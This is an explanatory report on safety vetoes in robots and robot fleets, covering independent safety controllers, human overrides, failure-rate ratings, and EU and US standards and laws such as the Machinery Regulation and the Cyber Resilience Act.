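Robots sometimes stop needlessly at the same time. Dust from building work could make every scanner in a hall report an obstacle, and two robots that meet in a narrow aisle may each wait for the other. Each veto works as designed, but the stopped robots can block a corridor, as robotaxis blocked streets when they stalled during San Francisco's blackout. A robot's veto can't replace a building's limits on crowding, because the robot has no information about how many others have stopped.

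### Tasks where stopping hurts

Some machines have no safe way to stop. Nesti and colleagues also tested Simplex on a motor-driven pendulum balanced upright, which falls over if the controller does nothing, so Simplex's simple controller had to keep it balanced. Similarly, cutting power to a walking humanoid could make it fall on someone. In the experiment with the wall switches, only the G1's arms froze, and separate software kept the robot standing.

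A robot holding a patient, or a fork in someone's mouth, may need to withdraw slowly instead of freezing, and that movement needs its own checks. When the operator of the G1 kept pushing at the 5-centimetre boundary, the arm returned to its starting position as a safety measure, but the filter did not check the return movement. The researchers had only made sure beforehand that the starting position was at least 10 centimetres from the wrong switch. The returning arm could have hit a person standing in its path.

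For such machines, engineers have to define and test a safe response for each stage of the task. This makes the veto more complicated, which gives it more ways to fail.

### What independence requires

A veto is most useful when the fault that produces a bad command cannot also disable the veto. Suppose a robot receives a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours, and its veto misses one in 1,000 such commands. If the veto's misses are independent of the faults that produce the commands, a dangerous command gets through about once in a million hours. If 5% of dangerous commands come from a fault that also disables the veto, one gets through about every 20,000 hours, which is fifty times as often.

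Separate hardware is the most obvious requirement. Nesti and colleagues instead ran the neural network and the safety software on one chip, separated by a program called a hypervisor. The safety software had its own processor cores and memory, and no internet access. This design saves space and money and protects against many software faults, but it has two weaknesses that a separate safety controller avoids: a broken board would disable both parts, and a flaw in the hypervisor could let an intruder pass from one to the other.

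If the veto needs electricity to apply the brakes, a dead battery disables it. Many industrial brakes instead use a spring to close and a current to stay open, so the robot stops when the power fails.

Two identical computers are not independent. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that they share design faults, and recommends different algorithms or sensors instead. In the rover, the safety software used only the laser scanner, while the complex controller could also use the camera. An image designed to fool the camera would not affect the safety stop, but a glass door that the laser passes through could mislead both programs.

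If the maker's update channel can replace both the main software and the veto, one faulty release or stolen key can defeat both. The veto should have its own signing key and release schedule, and its most important limits should change only when someone at the robot confirms it. The fleet manager can still be allowed to tighten a limit, for example when visitors enter a hall, but not to relax it beyond the robot's fixed maximum. Visiting every robot is expensive and delays repairs if the veto itself has a fault, so the safety controller should be simple enough that it rarely needs an update.

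### Who may override a veto

Robots will sometimes veto a command to move when they need to move, so someone must have the authority to overrule them. For example, a laser scanner can register steam from a kitchen as a wall, and a delivery cart that refuses to drive through the steam may be blocking the door.

Nesti and colleagues require a person to restart the robot after a serious stop, as do Liu and colleagues. In the switch experiment, the robot discards the operator's last command, and the operator has to recalibrate the system before giving a new one. The operator therefore can't get past the veto just by repeating a bad command.

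If the fleet manager can send the restart command, a faulty program or an intruder can overrule every veto as quickly as it can send bad orders. A safer override has to be given by a person at the robot, applies to one robot at a time, and expires after a few minutes. It can also limit the robot's speed and require the worker to hold down a button while the robot moves, so that letting go stops it. At 0.25 m/s, the robot in the braking example needs only 8 centimetres to stop.

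Robotaxis rarely have a worker nearby, so a remote override may be unavoidable. The operator can still require a separate decision for each car and prevent remote staff from changing the car's braking limits. Clearing hundreds of stopped cars would then take much longer, but one mistaken decision could not set them all moving.

Robots that can refuse orders may also be harder to command in an emergency. For example, a fire crew may want to move delivery robots out of a smoke-filled corridor while the smoke is triggering every robot's protective stop. A partial solution is to let robots refuse orders to move but never orders to stop. A car told to stop on a motorway would have to obey, though it may need some freedom to choose where.

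The severity of the problem depends on what the veto checks. A controller that only limits speed and force will seldom stop a rescuer from moving a robot slowly. A checker that interprets the purpose of an order could cause more trouble. In tests, one of RoboGuard's three rules was to avoid potentially hazardous areas, which could block firefighters from sending a robot into a burning building to look for people.

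RoboGuard allowed all ten harmless tasks on the real robot, but these involved finding objects and inspecting safe places, not emergencies. Before relying on such a checker, an operator should test it with the orders a fire crew or hospital evacuation team would give. If it refuses them, someone at the scene needs a way to switch off the rule that blocked them while keeping the limits on speed and force.

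## What safety standards and laws require

From 20 January 2027, European law will require driverless mobile machines to carry out their own safety functions even when a remote supervisor gives them orders. In effect, each machine will need a simple built-in way to refuse unsafe orders. Most other rules for robots cover one machine at a time, and many are voluntary.

Committees of companies, researchers and officials write safety standards. Nobody has to follow one unless a law or contract requires it. In the European Union, once the European Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. A maker who uses another method has to show separately that the machine meets those requirements.

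### Standards for different kinds of robot

All the standards in this table are voluntary.

| Standard | Edition | Robots covered | What it mainly treats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | 2025 | Industrial arms | One robot, or one work cell |
| ISO 3691-4 | 2023, due for revision | Driverless trucks and carts | One truck and the system that controls it |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Part 1 from 2020, reaffirmed in 2026; Part 2 from 2023; Part 3 from 2026 | Mobile robots in industrial workplaces | One robot in Part 1, a site's robots in Parts 2 and 3 |
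| ISO 13482 | 2014 (ISO has drafted a revision) | Personal care robots | One robot |
| UL 3300 | 2024 | Service, education and entertainment robots | One robot |
| ISO 25785-1 | Still a draft | Industrial robots that have to balance | One robot |

ISO (2025) added cybersecurity to its standard for industrial robot arms, but only as far as it affects safety. The standard also includes a "single-point-of-control" function, which prevents any other source, such as a server, from starting a robot while a person controls it locally. This would protect a technician working inside the robot's work cell.

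*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed both parts of ISO 10218:2025 under the Machinery Directive, which gave them a legal presumption of conformity on 7 September 2026. The listing ends with the directive on 20 January 2027. To keep the presumption after that, the standard needs a new listing under the regulation that replaces the directive.

For warehouse vehicles, ISO (2023) defines a "driverless truck system" as one or more trucks and the parts that manage them, which can include traffic control and communications, so the fleet manager can be part of the system. Most requirements still concern the truck itself, including its brakes, overspeed detection and detection of people in its path. The standard has no section on cybersecurity and doesn't cover the extra hazards of places open to the public.

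R15.08 is the only standard in the table with a part written explicitly for fleets. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, Part 2 covers robots adapted to a particular workplace, including groups that operate as one system, and Part 3 covers the duties of the company using them. Robotics 24/7's *Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Standard Now Available, A3 Announces at Pittsburgh Conference* describes Part 2 as requirements for integrating and configuring a robot or fleet at a site. A manufacturer's cloud service that commands robots at 100 unrelated sites doesn't fit this description well.

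Robots outside industry have fewer detailed standards. ISO 13482 covers robots that carry people, assist their movements or fetch things for them. UL 3300 covers hazards such as fire, electric shock and unsafe movement in robots for shops and homes. ISO 25785-1 will cover robots, such as humanoids, that can fall when their power is cut. A robot's compliance with any of these standards is little indication of how many other robots the same server controls.

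### How engineers rate a safety function

Two general standards, ISO 13849 and IEC 61508, describe how to make a safety function reliable enough. A safety function is the complete chain of components that prevents a particular injury, such as a scanner that detects a person, a controller that triggers the brake, and the brake that stops the wheels. Engineers first decide how reliable the chain must be, based on how badly the robot could hurt someone, how often people come near it, and whether they could get out of the way. They then estimate how often the chain would fail to stop the robot when it should.

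ISO 13849 grades the result by performance level (PL), from a to e. The second edition of IEC 61508 (2010) uses safety integrity levels (SIL), from 1 to 4. The last column of this table applies the limits to a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robots, each running 5,000 hours a year.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Comparable SIL | Expected failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
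| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | none | 50 to 500 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 15 to 50 |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 1 | 5 to 15 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 2 | 0.5 to 5 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3 | 0.05 to 0.5 |

The systems that driverless trucks use to detect people commonly need to meet performance level d (PL d). A scanner can fail without injuring anyone if nobody is in the truck's way at the time.

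To reach the higher levels, designers often use two channels, either of which can stop the robot. Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours (λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour), and a test every 1,000 hours finds any hidden failure. Both channels then fail independently between tests at a rate of about

λ²*T* = (10⁻⁵)² × 1,000 = 10⁻⁷ per hour

If 2% of failures have a cause that disables both channels, they add 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁷. This is two thirds of the total, 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is within PL d.

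ISO 13849 gives designers a scored checklist of measures against common-cause failures, such as keeping the cables of the two channels apart. But its β of 2%, the assumed share of dangerous failures that affect both channels at once, applies only to two channels inside one robot. The calculation doesn't cover anything that could disable the brakes of 1,000 robots together, so every robot in a fleet can have an excellent rating while the fleet still has a single point of failure.

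### Why the rating says little about a deliberate command

At the upper limit of PL d, the hypothetical fleet's 1,000 scanners would have about 0.001 dangerous failures per hour on average. An intruder who could change the scanners' settings might disable all of them within an hour. The rating is based on how often parts break, and there is no such rate for a deliberate attack.

A bad command can also cause harm while every safety function is working, as when a server sends a cart to park in front of a fire exit. The rating describes how reliably a safety function works, and this cart has no function for keeping exits clear.

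Programming mistakes need separate treatment too, because software doesn't wear out. IEC 61508 requires careful specifications, reviews and tests, which become stricter at higher SILs. This lowers the chance of a wrong speed limit in the safety controller. These requirements usually don't apply to the fleet manager, which designers leave unrated because they rely on the robot to protect people.

Safety standards don't completely separate failures from attacks. Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, engineers should analyse security threats if a malicious act is reasonably foreseeable. They can find detailed guidance in IEC 62443, which also provides the zones-and-conduits method. Its security levels describe what a system should withstand, from casual misuse at level 1 to attacks by skilled people with extensive resources at level 4. Engineers can't convert a security level into a PL because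 security levels don't give a probability of failure.

IEC 62443 suits fleets better than most robot standards because it covers a whole system of connected equipment. Separate parts of the series set requirements for the equipment's owner, the companies that install and maintain it, and the makers of its components. The series mainly protects against unauthorised access, so an authorised operator can still enter the wrong speed limit. In the United States, SwRI recommends similar guidance from NIST, the national standards institute. That guidance is also voluntary for private companies.

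### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is binding law. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 and applies to machines first sold or put into service in the EU from that date. A company that builds machines for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a retailer that designs its own warehouse robots must follow the rules too.

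Several requirements address faults described in earlier sections:

- Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, where the circumstances and risks call for it.
- Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and neither may the loss of a network connection.
- Makers must protect safety-critical software and data against both accidental and deliberate corruption.
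- The machine must record changes to its software, and logs of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload.
- An emergency stop must stay in effect until someone deliberately releases it, and the release alone must not restart the machine.

One researcher said an attacker could re-arm a Yarbo mower after someone had pressed its stop button. If so, a new mower with that flaw would probably break the last rule.

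The regulation also limits remote supervision of autonomous mobile machines. A supervisor may only stop a machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see its working area, directly or through cameras. The regulation doesn't specify how this applies to fleet management software that sends routes all day without a person watching. If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not operate. If a shared supervision server crashed, every machine that depends on it would therefore have to stop, and the maker has to ensure that they stop safely.

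Some provisions apply to more than a single machine. The legal definition of machinery includes an assembly of machines arranged and controlled "as an integral whole". Safety-related controls must work coherently across the assembly, and a stop control must also stop connected equipment if leaving it running would be dangerous. The robots in a warehouse with one fleet manager could plausibly count as an assembly, but thousands of mowers in separate gardens almost certainly don't, even if the same cloud service controls them.

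Fleet size also matters indirectly under the law. When the Commission decides which categories of machine need stricter assessment, it must consider how many people a hazard could affect. But it decides by category, such as a type of saw, not by a particular company's fleet.

The definition of a "substantial modification" leaves another gap. It covers physical or digital changes that create new hazards and require new protection, but only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan them. It therefore excludes a manufacturer's own planned over-the-air update, no matter how many robots receive it. The manufacturer must still correct machines that don't comply.

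### Changes in 2026

In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups asked to delay the cybersecurity requirements by almost eleven months, to the start date of the Cyber Resilience Act. They argued that the requirements were unclear, that the supporting standards would arrive too late, and that manufacturers would face two rounds of compliance work.

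The European Commission disagreed and foresaw no delay, according to the draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April. The standards bodies planned to publish EN 50742, a standard on protecting machines against corruption, in October 2026. That left about three months for the Commission to list it and for manufacturers to apply it. If no listed standard covers the new requirements, some high-risk machines need an independent assessment.

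The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then changed how the law treats AI in machines. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, such as a system that detects people so that a robot can stop, will move from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to put these requirements in place. The amendments quoted in IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* leave the January 2027 date for cybersecurity unchanged.

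The Machinery Regulation contains some rules for machines that learn. Their control systems must keep them within their defined task and movement space, and data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems must be available for a year. These rules limit what each robot does, so a shared model that makes every robot stop in the same doorway could still comply if the doorway is within the permitted space.

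### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is an EU law covering hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA, *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, 2026). Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). For an exploited flaw, a final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available.

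The rest of the act applies from 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to design products to protect against unauthorised access, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that is normally at least five years. The act also covers a maker's remote servers if the product needs them for one of its functions. This is an advance for fleets, because missing checks at the server exposed the DJI, Shark and Yarbo robots. However, software that a company writes only for its own fleet is not normally a product on the market, so the act may not cover it.

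Makers must report a vulnerability as actively exploited only if they have reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. Researchers acting in good faith found most of the flaws described earlier, so the makers would not have had to report those findings as exploited vulnerabilities. If a malicious actor has used the same flaw, a maker with poor access records may never find the evidence.

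Robot vacuums fall mainly under the CRA and product rules for radio equipment, because the Machinery Regulation excludes most household appliances. Existing cybersecurity rules for radio equipment protect networks, personal data and payments, but don't cover how a robot moves. These rules end on 11 December 2027, when the CRA takes over, according to CAICT's *The Commission issues (EU) 2026/339, replacing the Cybersecurity Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30*. Robot mowers generally count as machinery, so they must meet both the Machinery Regulation and the CRA.

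### Rules for vehicles, and American recalls

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to have a cybersecurity management system, monitor attacks on their vehicles, and report to the approval authority at least once a year. UN Regulation 156 sets similar rules for software updates. Carmakers must protect updates against tampering, keep records of the software on each vehicle, and make sure that a failed update leaves the vehicle with its old version or in a safe state. Both regulations have applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024.

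These regulations come closer to covering the fleet than a test of one car does, because inspectors examine the maker's entire process. But Regulation 156 doesn't require a staged release, so a maker can send a properly signed and documented update to every car on the same day.

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles instead of using the UN system, and no agency approves an update in advance. A carmaker's duty to report a safety defect begins only when it determines that one exists. The company then has five working days to report it to NHTSA, the traffic safety regulator, and must offer a free repair. NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses. The detailed account of the Jeep update exists because of this law.

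Consumer robots fall under the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). A company must report to the CPSC within 24 hours of receiving information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard. No federal agency has general recall powers over industrial robots comparable to the CPSC's. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, mainly regulates employers, who must protect workers from recognised serious hazards and report deaths and certain severe injuries. Those rules would not require an employer to report a fleet-wide standstill in a warehouse if no one was injured.

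Governments can also regulate a fleet as a whole. China paused new robotaxi permits after the Wuhan outage. A 2024 California law requires robotaxi companies, from July 2026, to direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of a message from emergency officials. This is one of the few legal duties that apply to an entire fleet. It depends on central control, since a company can't redirect cars that have lost their connection.

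### Hospital robots that are not medical devices

A cart that carries linen doesn't diagnose or treat anyone, so it normally isn't a medical device and isn't subject to the strict approval and reporting rules for surgical robots. In the EU, the cart has to meet the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act. In the United States, OSHA's rules protect the hospital's staff but not its patients or visitors. The FDA still has some authority over ultraviolet lamps and laser scanners, even in products without a medical purpose, because they emit radiation.

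The voluntary standards also fit poorly. ISO excludes healthcare robots from its standard for industrial arms, and its truck standard leaves out hazards specific to public places. R15.08 assumes that the people around the robots are trained, but a patient's visiting relatives aren't. ISO 13482 may be the closest match, but its 2014 edition was written for care robots, and a 20-cart delivery service has different hazards.

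### One order to 2,000 carts

Suppose that in March 2027 an employee's typing error causes a manufacturer's server to send 2,000 new delivery carts, 20 in each of 100 European hospitals, to the nearest lift at the same moment. Every cart drives slowly and avoids people, but together they block the corridors.

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring prevention, because it requires that errors in control logic not create hazards. The maker would have to consider this order if the server is part of the carts' control system, or if the carts and server form an assembly. If a hospital bought the fleet manager from a separate software company, responsibility is less clear and might fall on whoever combined the carts and the software. The regulation does not specifically require the maker to limit how many carts one order can move or to try the order at one hospital first.

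The requirements for reporting and repairing a failure depend partly on its cause. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for important services, requires many hospitals to report incidents that severely disrupt their work.

| Duty | Typing error | Intruder with a stolen password |
|---|---|---|
| Maker reports | To national machinery authorities, if the carts break the rules and endanger people | The same, and a severe incident to the CRA platform within 24 hours |
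| Hospital reports | Under NIS2, if the disruption is severe | The same |
| Maker repairs | Must correct, withdraw or recall carts that break the rules | The same; the CRA's repair duties cover only carts sold from 11 December 2027 |

The maker could argue that no cart broke any rule, since each one behaved as designed. An authority could reply that a control system able to block 100 hospitals is itself unsafe. The regulation's wording partly supports the authority, but a court might have to decide.

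The case would be easier to judge if the server had instead commanded the carts to drive at twice their safe speed and they had done so. Each cart would have failed to perform its own safety function, and the maker would clearly have to correct all 2,000.

### Whether existing duties already cover fleets

Manufacturers can reasonably object that lawmakers don't need a separate rule for every fleet-wide fault. A law that forbids hazardous control errors already covers errors nobody has thought of, while a fixed limit, such as 100 robots per command, could be too strict for a warehouse and too lax for a hospital. IEC 62443 and R15.08 give engineers methods for handling connected systems. EU employers must also assess the risks that equipment creates for their workers, which should include the risk of carts crowding a corridor.

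This argument is strong for a single site, because a warehouse company that owns the robots, runs the server and knows the building can assess all three together. It is weaker when one maker's server controls robots for many customers. Each hospital can assess its own corridors but may not know that 99 others depend on the same server, and the maker can approve the cart without seeing the corridors.

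Reporting has the same weakness. If an intruder blocks all 100 hospitals, the maker has to report the whole attack. If a typing error blocks them, the only reports may come from individual hospitals that consider their own disruption severe enough, and these go to authorities in several countries. Someone then has to notice that the reports describe the same order.
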